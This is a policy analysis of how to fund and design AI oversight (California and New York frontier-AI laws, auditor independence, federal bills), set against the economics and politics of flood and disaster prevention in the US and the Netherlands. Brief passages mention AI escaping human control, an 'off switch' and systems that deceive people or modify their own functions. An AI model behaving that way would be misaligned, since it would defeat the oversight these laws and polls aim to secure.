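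A list of auditors might, oddly, cost several times as much as enforcing the law on frontier developers. The cost also shows a weakness of fee funding in a small industry. If 50 auditors registered and covered the whole cost, each would owe between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could pay that easily, but a new company with five specialists might not be able to. The auditors would try to pass the fee on to developers, but developers could decline to buy the audits, which are voluntary.

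The ballot measure would create a stronger regulator, a commission with the power to certify frontier companies every year, delay some increases in capability, and issue emergency orders. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature on budgets, estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars, based on its long list of tasks and the price of AI experts. Companies would pay registration fees and up to 0.5% of their California revenue. To raise $30 million at the full rate, the state would need only $6 billion of such revenue across the industry. If the first fees weren't enough to set up the commission, the state could lend it up to $10 million.

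So an industry of this size can afford a fee-funded regulator. The office also warned that the rules might lead companies to change their research or investment plans, which could reduce tax revenue. It couldn't say whether they would, and it had no figure for the lost revenue, which could be much larger than the commission's budget.

### Testing the cost arguments

The opponents haven't put a figure on compliance costs either. The Business Software Alliance's six-page letter against SB 813 contains no estimate. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 would lead to costly and inconsistent audits and would stifle innovation, but the committee's summary includes no estimate. The chatbot exercise mentioned earlier is one of the few attempts to put a number on these costs, though it didn't measure them.

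As a hypothetical example, suppose that complying with SB 53 and the RAISE Act takes a developer 20 people at $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. Both laws apply their heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the smallest of these would spend about 1.6% of its revenue. Anthropic, at its revenue rate from the first half of 2026, would spend about 0.025%. Its added cost would be lower still, because it already publishes long safety documents when it releases a model, and New York accepts such a document as the required report.

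SB 1047 might have cost developers much more, because it could have required them to hold back a finished model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection insisted that the bill's requirements were "not onerous", pointing out that they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. As a reply, this is stronger on the concern about small firms than on the concern about cost, since a delayed release can cost a large developer far more than paperwork does.

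Small firms had a better case against the early drafts. Many start-ups fine-tune existing models, meaning they train them a little further for their own purposes. Legislators addressed this problem by amending SB 1047 to cover a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million. Under the RAISE Act, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish reports and disclose incidents if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but few companies that can afford that much computing are small in the ordinary sense. SB 813 and AB 1405, by contrast, cover auditors of AI systems in general, and a new audit firm could well be small.

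The complaint about conflicting state rules also has some merit. New York requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Pozza and colleagues describe the New York law as another unique state standard. But a developer can obey both laws by reporting to both states within 72 hours, and one safety framework could largely serve for both because New York copied much of California's language. So far, developers mostly face duplicated work, with few if any cases where obeying one state means disobeying another. Fifty states with different definitions and deadlines would be a more serious problem.

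Republican representative Erin Houchin said that a patchwork of fifty state laws would leave the United States "falling behind China", in a statement from the sponsors of the draft Great American AI Act quoted by FedScoop. Her argument is hard to apply to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which mostly require developers to write reports and don't make them wait for permission to release a model. The RAISE Act also applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a Chinese developer that met the size thresholds and sold its model there would have the same duties. Houchin's argument would have been stronger against SB 1047, which would have banned the release of dangerous models, and would be stronger still against a long pause.

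Opponents have also called catastrophic harm too speculative to justify regulation. According to the analysis for the California Legislature, however, waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities suddenly leapt. A rough calculation can test both views. Suppose the law costs the state $2 million a year and each of five developers $8 million, for a total of $42 million. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Fifty-one deaths at $10 million each come to $510 million. If a catastrophe of that size were the only danger, the law would have to lower its yearly chance by about 8 percentage points to be worth the money, which seems implausible. For a disaster that killed 10,000 people, a reduction of about 1 in 2,400 would be enough.

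So opponents can reasonably doubt that reporting rules prevent enough damage from small disasters to justify their cost. The case for the rules depends on preventing large disasters, whose probability nobody knows. It also depends on the reports changing what developers do, and neither law has been in force long enough to show whether that happens.

The Business Software Alliance made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. SB 813 calls audits voluntary, but it makes an audit done to an identified standard relevant in lawsuits over harm from AI. Companies may then buy audits mainly to protect themselves in court. The trade group asked for a clause preventing anyone from using the lack of an audit to prove negligence. The final law says that failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability, but it has no clause about the lack of an audit. Supporters may welcome that omission,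 since the fear of lawsuits is one of the few reasons the law gives a developer to hire an auditor.

### An auditor who needs the client back

Private auditing has advantages for a state. It needs few public employees, and audit firms can pay the salaries AI specialists expect, which the federal centre can't. Firms can also develop different methods, and a developer can hire one long before a legislature agrees on a new agency's budget.

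Anthropic has moved towards supporting compulsory checks of this kind. In 2024 it wanted industry, government and academia to work out a testing system together over several years. In June 2026 Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a qualified third party should have to test the most powerful models, and that the government should be able to block the release of an unsafe one. The company's accompanying proposal would have developers "engage" their evaluator, who would publish a review and would not be allowed a financial interest in the developer. But an evaluator with no shares in a developer could still depend on it for business.

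SB 813 lets an auditor accept market rates from the company it assesses but forbids any payment that depends on the result. Suppose an auditor has five clients who each pay $2 million a year. If it gives one of them a bad report, it still collects that year's $2 million. But the client can hire someone else the next year, which would cut the auditor's income by a fifth, and both sides can understand this without a contract that mentions the result.

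The best evidence on the problem comes from audits of factory pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required environmental audits of these plants, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly picked 233 plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

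Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

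The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements or the bonuses mattered most. But it does show that auditors reported very differently when they no longer depended on the plants. Random assignment also makes it hard to attribute the difference to better plants or better auditors in the new system.

Two differences make the result harder to apply to AI. First, a technician can measure smoke again to learn whether the first reading was honest, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. This could make AI audits easier to distort, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false number. Second, Gujarat's pollution regulator could punish plants, sometimes by closing them, whereas a truthful report about an AI model may change nothing if nobody has the power to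 act on it.

California adopted none of the main changes that Duflo and colleagues tested. Its developers will choose their auditors and pay them directly, and neither law provides for a second team to repeat the work. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law stops them only from seeking or accepting one while taking part in the audit. It also requires auditors to avoid financial interests that could impair their independence, and it protects their employees if they report wrongdoing. These rules should deter open corruption, but an auditor can still hope for a job or a renewed contract afterwards.

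California could fix much of this without hiring many inspectors. Developers could pay into a common fund, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, and the state could assign the auditors and have a second firm repeat a sample of their tests. The state would need enough experts to run the system, but far fewer than it would need to test every model itself. The bigger obstacle is that audits in California are voluntary. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could decline the audit, so this system works only where the law makes audits compulsory, as it does in Illinois.

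### Three federal alternatives

MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported that Newsom called for action "from every level of government" when he signed the California bills. The federal government's main response that month was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A company that signed the accord and then dismissed its independent auditor would break a promise to the president, but not a law. No agency could take it to court, so even New York's small fines are a stronger sanction.

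The Great American AI Act's ban on state regulation of frontier development would override some of the state rules, though states could still regulate models after release and pass general laws that also apply to AI. New York's requirement for quarterly reports on models used inside a company would clearly be at risk. California's registry of auditors might survive because it regulates a profession rather than a model.

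The draft would give developers one national rule and, in return, require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. Pre-emption would take effect without any spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million a year that the draft authorises for the federal centre. Congress could therefore remove the state overseers and leave the national one on its present budget.

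A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a much stronger overseer, a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Developers would have to submit plans to the department before building an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one. The bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, along with systems that show warning signs such as an ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. All advanced AI development would stop until the department had written its safety rules.

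That pause would cost far more than the department's own budget. If a two-week halt cost $500 million, the upper-end estimate given earlier, a pause lasting through a year of rule-writing would tie up about $13 billion of Anthropic's computing capacity. Even a tenth of that would be many times the budget of any overseer in the state laws.

The argument about China is strongest here, since a country that stops its own developers can't stop anyone else's. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Under his bill, the new department would work with the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligent AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for tighter controls, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but didn't endorse the ban, saying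 he preferred a more measured approach.

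## Disaster prevention and the voters who are said not to reward it

Legislators have few precedents for deciding what to spend on AI oversight, but many for spending on floods, fires and hurricanes. Disaster experts have long complained that American governments spend too little before disasters and far more afterwards. Political scientists have often blamed voters, arguing that they reward politicians who send cheques to flood victims but not those who pay for levees, because nobody notices the damage a levee prevents.

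### What the election returns show

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Healy and Malhotra studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in the 3,141 counties of the United States, except those in Alaska, which doesn't report its votes by county. For each county they recorded how the president's party did, how much damage natural disasters caused in the previous three years, and how much the federal government spent there on disasters over the same period.

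Federal accounts give each spending programme a code, so disaster spending can be sorted into relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for ruined crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood-control works and planning for hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004 disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year, and the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents for each dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, and most of that 5 cents went to a firefighting programme related mainly to terrorism.

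Counties that receive a lot of relief may differ in many ways from those that receive none, including in how they usually vote. Healy and Malhotra therefore compared each county with itself in other years and controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. They also controlled for disaster damage and for how the president's party had previously done in the county. This let them test whether the party did better than expected where spending had been unusually high.

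When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, which works out at roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief spent on shared purposes such as debris removal. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so some of voters' apparent indifference to prevention may be indifference to any spending that doesn't reach people as a payment.

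Healy and Malhotra also tested other explanations. If voters were crediting the wrong president, projects begun and finished within one presidential term should have won more votes than the rest, but they didn't. Larger projects, which ought to be easier to notice, won no votes either. It also made little difference whether the government spent the money just before an election or earlier. But Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't tell whether voters had ignored the projects or had never heard of them.

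### How $1 becomes $15

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the benefits of preparedness that voters were overlooking. They tested whether counties that received more preparedness money over two election cycles suffered less damage in the next one, allowing for earlier damage and relief. On average, 1% more preparedness spending was associated with 0.105% less damage.

To turn this into dollars, they took the average damage per cycle, $47 billion, and found that 0.105% of it is about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase cost $6.7 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

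$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

of damage avoided per dollar in a single election cycle. A levee lasts longer than four years, so they added the later benefits, assuming that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that the protection wears out at 6% a year. Over a four-year cycle these rates compound to 17% and 26%, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about two-thirds of the one before. The whole series adds up to about $15.

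The margin of error on the 0.105% alone implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 for this figure, though even $3 is a good return. The figure is also an average for past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project may be worth less if the government has already done the most urgent ones. They calculate that an extra $1 per American, or about $291 million, would have produced a net gain of around $4 billion if the average held.

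People arguing for prevention often cite two other ratios. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit organisation that Congress established, found that federal mitigation grants save $6 for every $1. A 2024 study for the US Chamber of Commerce and the insurer Allstate put the saving at $13.

| Estimate | Saved per $1 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| County data, one election cycle | $7.37 | Damage to property and crops |
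| County data, all future years | About $15 | The same, discounted |
| Building Sciences institute | $6 | Property damage, deaths, injuries and interrupted business |
| Chamber of Commerce and Allstate | $13 | $6 of damage and clean-up, $7 of wider economic losses |

The $13 is higher than the $6 mainly because the Chamber's study adds a large sum for lost jobs, income and output. Healy and Malhotra's $15 doesn't confirm the $13, because it leaves out those losses and counts only damage. Healy and Malhotra also compared recorded damage across counties, while the other two studies modelled what disasters would do with and without protection. Modellers have to assume how often floods will come, and assuming more frequent floods can make the estimated saving much larger.

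The sponsors may matter too, since an insurer gains when someone else pays to protect the houses it insures. But *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief by the 2035 Initiative, cites expert estimates of $4 to $15, and prevention pays for itself anywhere in that range.

### Asking people instead of counting their votes

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that researchers had misjudged voters, who look foolish for refusing to reward prevention if it is such a good bargain. Healy and Malhotra inferred what people valued from how they voted. Gilens and colleagues instead asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023.

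They explained the difference between prevention and relief and asked respondents which the government should put first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention, 20% chose relief and the rest chose "other". Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government put prevention first. They also asked separately about spending more on each, reminding respondents that this might require a tax increase. On average, respondents favoured spending more on both, with slightly stronger support for prevention.

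People can easily give a pollster sensible answers, so the researchers looked for signs that the opinions were real. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. They also tested whether support held up against opposing arguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had also read the case for relief. Support for putting relief first fell by a similar amount, from 0.61 to 0.55.

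In another test, respondents rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on either prevention or relief, and others had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention raised support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief did. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

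The wording may have made prevention more popular with respondents. The survey defined it as the government spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which suggests that the spending will work. A real voter has to judge whether a particular drainage scheme will work and whether the county needs it. The surveys also mentioned taxes without saying how much they would rise.

Covid-19 may also have influenced responses in 2021. When the researchers repeated the questions in 2023, support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, twice the fall for relief, although respondents still strongly preferred to put prevention first.

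Ballot measures show how people vote on real proposals. Gilens and colleagues found 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention that state legislatures put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters over a similar period. Some were expensive, including $800 million for flood mitigation in Texas and $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey.

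Only 11 measures were put to a vote and nine passed (82%), so one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the general rate. Legislators also choose when to hold these votes, and sometimes wait until after a disaster. The record is still hard to reconcile with the idea that voters won't pay for prevention, though it doesn't show that prevention is unusually popular.

### Votes that nobody knew to cast

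The two sets of findings can both be true. Healy and Malhotra observed people who might never have heard of the preparedness projects in their county, while Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had done. A voter who wants better levees may still not reward a president for a levee she doesn't know about. Voters usually know about relief, because it follows an event that is already in the news and sometimes arrives in their bank accounts.

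Project Impact, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran in the late 1990s, provides some support for this explanation. It gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than in others. They call this only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

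In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) tested a related idea, that people undervalue prevention because they don't know how well it works. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino treat this as evidence of public resistance to long-term investment, whereas Gilens and colleagues see it as evidence of support. Gilens and colleagues' reading is better, because federal authorities spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, and the median respondent wanted preparedness to get a much larger share than that.

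A random third of the respondents first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave about $5 million more to preparedness than people who hadn't read this. Such a modest effect from so dramatic a claim suggests that persuading people of the value of prevention would help only a little, since most of them already accept it. The experiment didn't test whether people know what their own government has built, and ignorance of that would explain the election returns.

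Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through disasters did not support preparedness more than anyone else, whether they reported the experience themselves or lived in a county with recorded damage. This finding is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people pay for protection after a disaster has hurt them.

A disaster that dominates the national news may do more than a local one to build support for prevention. In January 2005 California's water department published a warning about the Central Valley's levees, which experts called a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, and the proposal won an even larger share of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money.

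Such attention may not last. Late in 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. Healy and Malhotra cite this as a sign of fading interest. It probably is, but the comparison exaggerates the fall because the first figure includes people's second priorities and the second does not.

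### Officials who expect no thanks

Politicians may also fail to recognize voters' support for preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both legislators and the public were open to spending more on preparedness. Telling people about past disaster losses raised support even without a forecast of future losses. Gilens and colleagues report from the same study that people wanted their states to spend about six times as much as they did on both preparedness and relief.

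The legislators nevertheless said that they were less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. This seems to be partly because they misjudge public opinion, since Gilens and colleagues also report that legislators think their constituents care more about relief. But correcting this mistake might not change much, because a legislator who knows that voters like prevention can still reasonably doubt that they will remember it on election day. The county results suggest that this doubt is justified.

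The doubt that voters reward prevention can also sustain itself. An official who expects no reward for a flood wall has little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it, and the next election seems to confirm that they don't care. After a flood, victims can organise and demand help, but the people a flood wall will save can't, because they don't know who they are.

Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers behind the 2021 and 2023 surveys, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that politicians who assume voters will punish them for spending on prevention are wrong. He adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain why people need it. Many proposals fail to meet at least one of those conditions. The 2035 Initiative goes further in its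 brief, telling legislators that supporting preparedness can improve their chances of re-election. The surveys make that plausible, but apart from the hint from Project Impact, nobody has yet shown it in election results.

### A reserved fund and an administration that stopped using it

FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme was meant to make disaster prevention depend less on politicians' attention. A 2018 law lets FEMA set aside up to 6% of what it expects to spend on certain kinds of post-disaster aid and use the money to prepare for later disasters. A year of expensive disasters would therefore leave more money for prevention, without Congress having to vote on each project. States, tribes and local governments competed for grants to improve drainage, strengthen buildings or protect power and water supplies.

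In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, which it called "wasteful and ineffective", and cancelling applications from fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Waste is a respectable reason for closing a programme, but it doesn't seem to turn the public against prevention in general. Respondents surveyed by Gilens and colleagues found several other reasons for preferring relief to prevention more persuasive than the risk of corruption.

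A group of states sued FEMA in July 2025, arguing that the administration couldn't abandon a programme that Congress had created and funded. In August Richard Stearns, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, barred FEMA from spending the money on other things while the case continued. In December he ruled that ending the programme was unlawful and ordered FEMA to reverse its decision.

The case complicates the theory that protective programmes last when they have their own source of money. The reserved share meant that BRIC didn't have to compete for funding in Congress every year, but an administration that disliked the programme could still stop the grants. Because the programme was set out in law rather than left to the administration's discretion, the states had grounds to take FEMA to court. But the ruling came eight months after the cancellation, and a town can't put a half-planned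 drainage project out to tender while its funding depends on a lawsuit.

### Support for AI rules without a price

Nobody has done an equivalent of the county election study for AI, because governments have spent too little on AI safety for voters to reward or punish them for it. The evidence consists of polls, which have the same weaknesses as the disaster surveys and some others.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute wrote the questions and ran the survey itself, using online panels that people choose to join. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions, which is unusual for regulation.

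The size of these majorities depends partly on the alternatives offered. Mandatory standards were described as protecting against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control, while no regulation was described as leaving users responsible for illegal activity. Few people would choose the second. Support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38% when the alternative included guardrails. The finding that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems comes from a question that asked only whether people agreed, with no description of how the switch would work or what anyone would give up to have it.

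The questions closest to the federal testing centre's work produced smaller majorities. Testing the most capable models for national security had 59% support, the lowest of the eight versions of federal oversight the institute asked about. About two-thirds of Democrats and of Republicans favoured authorising the federal AI testing office, but Congress hasn't passed the bill to authorise it. This fits the pattern in disaster policy, where broad approval puts little pressure on any particular legislator.

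The institute says its questions mentioned drawbacks such as slower innovation, but its report describes no question that included a specific monetary cost for people to accept. The polls on AI standards and asteroid defence mentioned earlier didn't include one either.

Of these surveys, Bechtel and Mannino's came closest to giving respondents a price. They described a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years, and randomly set the dam's cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Support averaged about 63 on a 100-point scale at $14 million and was only about 5 points higher at $2 million. People seem to react weakly to the cost of a public project, perhaps because they don't picture themselves paying it. The question stated what the dam would cost the local government, but not what each household would owe.

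A poll on AI could easily do better. The $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte wanted for the testing centre comes to about 29 cents per American. Even with Yann LeCun's very low estimate of extinction risk, the earlier calculation would justify spending up to $50 per person each year. Pollsters could ask random groups of voters about a tax of one amount or the other and see how far support fell at the higher one. They could also ask about compliance costs, which most people would experience as a more expensive subscription or a longer wait for a new model. Someone happy to pay 29 cents a year for more testers might object to paying $5 a month more for a chatbot.

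## Flood defences and water boards in the Netherlands and New Orleans

People who live behind Dutch dikes get a yearly bill for them from their water board, a regional public body that maintains dikes, pumps and waterways. The Netherlands has 21 water boards, the oldest of which date from the Middle Ages. Residents elect most of the members every four years, and a few seats are reserved for farmers and nature managers. Each board sets its own tax rates and can raise them without a referendum. In New Orleans, local levee boards maintain defences that the federal government mostly paid for, and they usually need voters' approval to raise a tax.

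### What changed after the 1953 flood

Dutch water boards were elected and had their own money, but they did not prevent the flood of 1953. On 1 February a storm broke the dikes in the south-west Netherlands in 67 places, killing more than 1,800 people and flooding over 150,000 hectares. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, reported losses of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders, roughly a tenth of the country's GDP.

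Before the 1953 flood, the Dutch had no specified safety level for their dikes and strengthened them mainly from practical experience, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*. Engineers had long built each dike to withstand the highest flood recorded at that spot. In 1940 a government committee concluded that floods had no practical upper limit, so any dike could fail. The government therefore knew about the problem 13 years before it paid to deal with it, although the country was under German occupation for five of those years.

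After the flood the government quickly appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission. It advised closing four of the delta's six sea arms with dams. The other two had to stay open for ships going to Rotterdam and Antwerp, so the dikes along them would need raising. A dam across an inlet protects everyone living around the inlet, whichever water board they pay, and few boards could have afforded one. Parliament passed a Delta Act in 1958, and the national treasury paid for most of the construction.

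The Netherlands did not finish these dams and barriers, called the Delta Works, until 1997. Fishermen and environmentalists opposed damming the Eastern Scheldt, one of the four inlets, so the government built a more expensive barrier there, with gates that close only in a storm.

### How high to build a dike

In October 1953 the director of a hydraulic laboratory asked Van Dantzig and his colleagues how high the dikes should be, and they gave a provisional answer that December. In the simplest version of the method, the planner adds the cost of raising a dike by X metres to the losses that floods will still cause, and looks for the X that makes this total as small as possible:

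kX + pVe^(−aX)/d

Here k is the cost of each extra metre, p is the present chance of a flood in any year, and V is the loss if one happens. The chance of a flood falls as the dike gets higher, and a sets how fast. The expected loss each year is pVe^(−aX). Dividing this by the discount rate, d, gives the sum the government would have to invest today to cover that loss every year from the interest.

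Another metre costs k and reduces the expected future losses by apVe^(−aX)/d. The planner should keep building until the two are equal, which gives

X = (1/a) × ln(apV/(kd))

Van Dantzig's cautious values for central Holland were 42 million guilders for k, 0.0038 for p (a flood about once in 263 years), 10 billion guilders for V and 2.6 for a. For d he used 2%, the interest rate minus the growth of national wealth. Then apV is 98.8 million and kd is 0.84 million, a ratio of about 118. The natural logarithm of 118 is 4.77, and dividing that by 2.6 gives 1.83 metres.

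Van Dantzig calculated that the existing dikes, which could withstand a sea level of 4.25 metres, should be raised by 1.83 metres to withstand about 6.1 metres. He also allowed for sinking land and later repairs, and thought roughly 6 metres would be safe enough. Raising the dikes would cost 77 million guilders, plus the cost of starting the work, and would reduce the present value of expected flood losses from 1.9 billion guilders to 16 million.

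| Assumptions | Extra height | Yearly chance of a flood afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Van Dantzig's values | 1.83 m | 1 in 31,000 |
| Discount rate of 4% | 1.57 m | 1 in 15,500 |
| Loss of 5 billion guilders | 1.57 m | 1 in 15,500 |
| Loss of 1 billion guilders | 0.95 m | 1 in 3,100 |
| Loss of 20 billion guilders | 2.10 m | 1 in 62,000 |

Doubling the discount rate makes future floods seem less costly and lowers the best dike height by 27 centimetres. Halving the value of the land behind the dike and everything on it has the same effect. Either change saves only about 11 million guilders but doubles the chance of a flood. If the land and everything on it were worth less than 85 million guilders, it would be best not to raise the dike at all.

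Van Dantzig could estimate a from 50 years of tide records at the Hook of Holland, but Jones had to assume a value for α, the corresponding parameter in his AI model.

Even so, Van Dantzig doubted some of his own inputs. He found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at an arbitrary moment. He also didn't know how to value the lives lost. He noticed that the state spent very large sums per life in a few cases that appealed to the public imagination, and refused much smaller sums in others.

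One option was to double V to allow for deaths and for the disorder that follows a flood. Based on the losses of 1953, this would price each life at about a million guilders. The article prints 100,000, which seems to be a slip, and rejects even that as too high for a general norm. Doubling V adds only 27 centimetres to the dike's height. Van Dantzig concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose the number.

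In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, the Dutch economist Eijgenraam (2006) called Van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" because it returns a dike to the same flood probability after each investment. A flood destroys more every decade in a growing economy. Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* argues that planners should instead keep the expected yearly loss within a constant range. If wealth behind the dike grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, so the chance of a flood has to halve in that time.

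### A minimum for every resident

The legal standards that followed the Delta Commission's work ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper rivers to 1 in 10,000 around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. These figures were the yearly odds of the water level that a dike had to withstand, so they aren't quite comparable with the flood probabilities in the table. The standards reflected Van Dantzig's reasoning that people should spend more to protect places where a flood would destroy more.

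That reasoning gives less protection to people who live where there is little to destroy. Since 2017 Dutch law has set standards for the chance of a flood itself, and has added a minimum level of protection, under which a person's chance of dying in a flood should be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The Delta Programme, the national plan for flood safety and fresh water, aims to give everyone this minimum by 2050.

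Suppose a flood in a rural area would kill 1% of the people it reached, and half the residents could leave in time. A resident's yearly risk of death is then the yearly chance of a flood divided by 200. To keep that risk to 1 in 100,000, the chance of a flood can't exceed 1 in 500. This limit would still apply if a cost-benefit calculation recommended only 1 in 300. Around a large city, the economic optimum is usually stricter, so it sets the standard. Officials also tightened some standards where a single flood could kill very many people.

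The minimum can be an expensive way to save lives. If 500 people live in that rural area, moving from 1 in 300 to 1 in 500 saves about one life every 300 years. At $10 million a life and a discount rate of 2%, that is worth $1.7 million today, and strengthening a few kilometres of dike could easily cost more. A health economist might prefer to spend the money on hospitals. The argument for the minimum is that people who pay the same kind of tax should have a basic level of safety, whatever their houses are worth. Such a rule could have justified repairing the levee at Pajaro, California, which failed the American cost-benefit formula because property there was cheap.

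The Dutch still disagree about how to apply the standards. A dike project on Schiermonnikoog, an island with about a thousand residents, is on hold partly because of a dispute over which standard to use, according to written answers to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer).

### What the Dutch pay now

The water boards pay for ordinary upkeep from their own taxes, which raise more than €3 billion a year, including money for sewage treatment. When a dike no longer meets the national standard, the board that manages it pays 10% of the cost of strengthening it. All the boards together pay another 40%, and the national government pays half. A board with a long dike and few taxpayers therefore doesn't have to pay for a large project by itself.

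The government's share comes from the Delta Fund, a reserved part of the national budget. The Delta Programme expects to have about €29 billion from 2015 to 2050 for measures that will cost about €38 billion, plus or minus €4 billion. An earlier estimate, in the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund*, put the shortfall at only €3.4 billion.

Reserving the money makes it easier to plan decades ahead, but politicians can still influence it. Parliament sets the fund's budget by law every year, most recently in Staatsblad's *Wet van 8 april 2026 tot vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat* (2026). According to a budget document on Rijksfinanciën, the fund overspent in 2025, and its cash no longer matched its plans partly because the government had withheld its adjustment for rising prices. Officials moved about €225 million into 2026 to close the gap.

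The Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year in total, or about 1% of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that Co Verdaas, who oversees the Delta Programme, called in September for at least 2% of GDP. He wants billions of euros' worth of new pumps and early work on replacing the storm barrier near Rotterdam. He made the request after a summer of drought rather than a flood, 73 years after the disaster that led to the Delta Works.

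### New Orleans after Hurricane Betsy

New Orleans also got its modern defences after a disaster. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers finished a plan for the city in 1962. Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of New Orleans in September 1965, and Congress authorised the project the next month. The federal government was to pay 70% of the construction cost and local bodies 30%.

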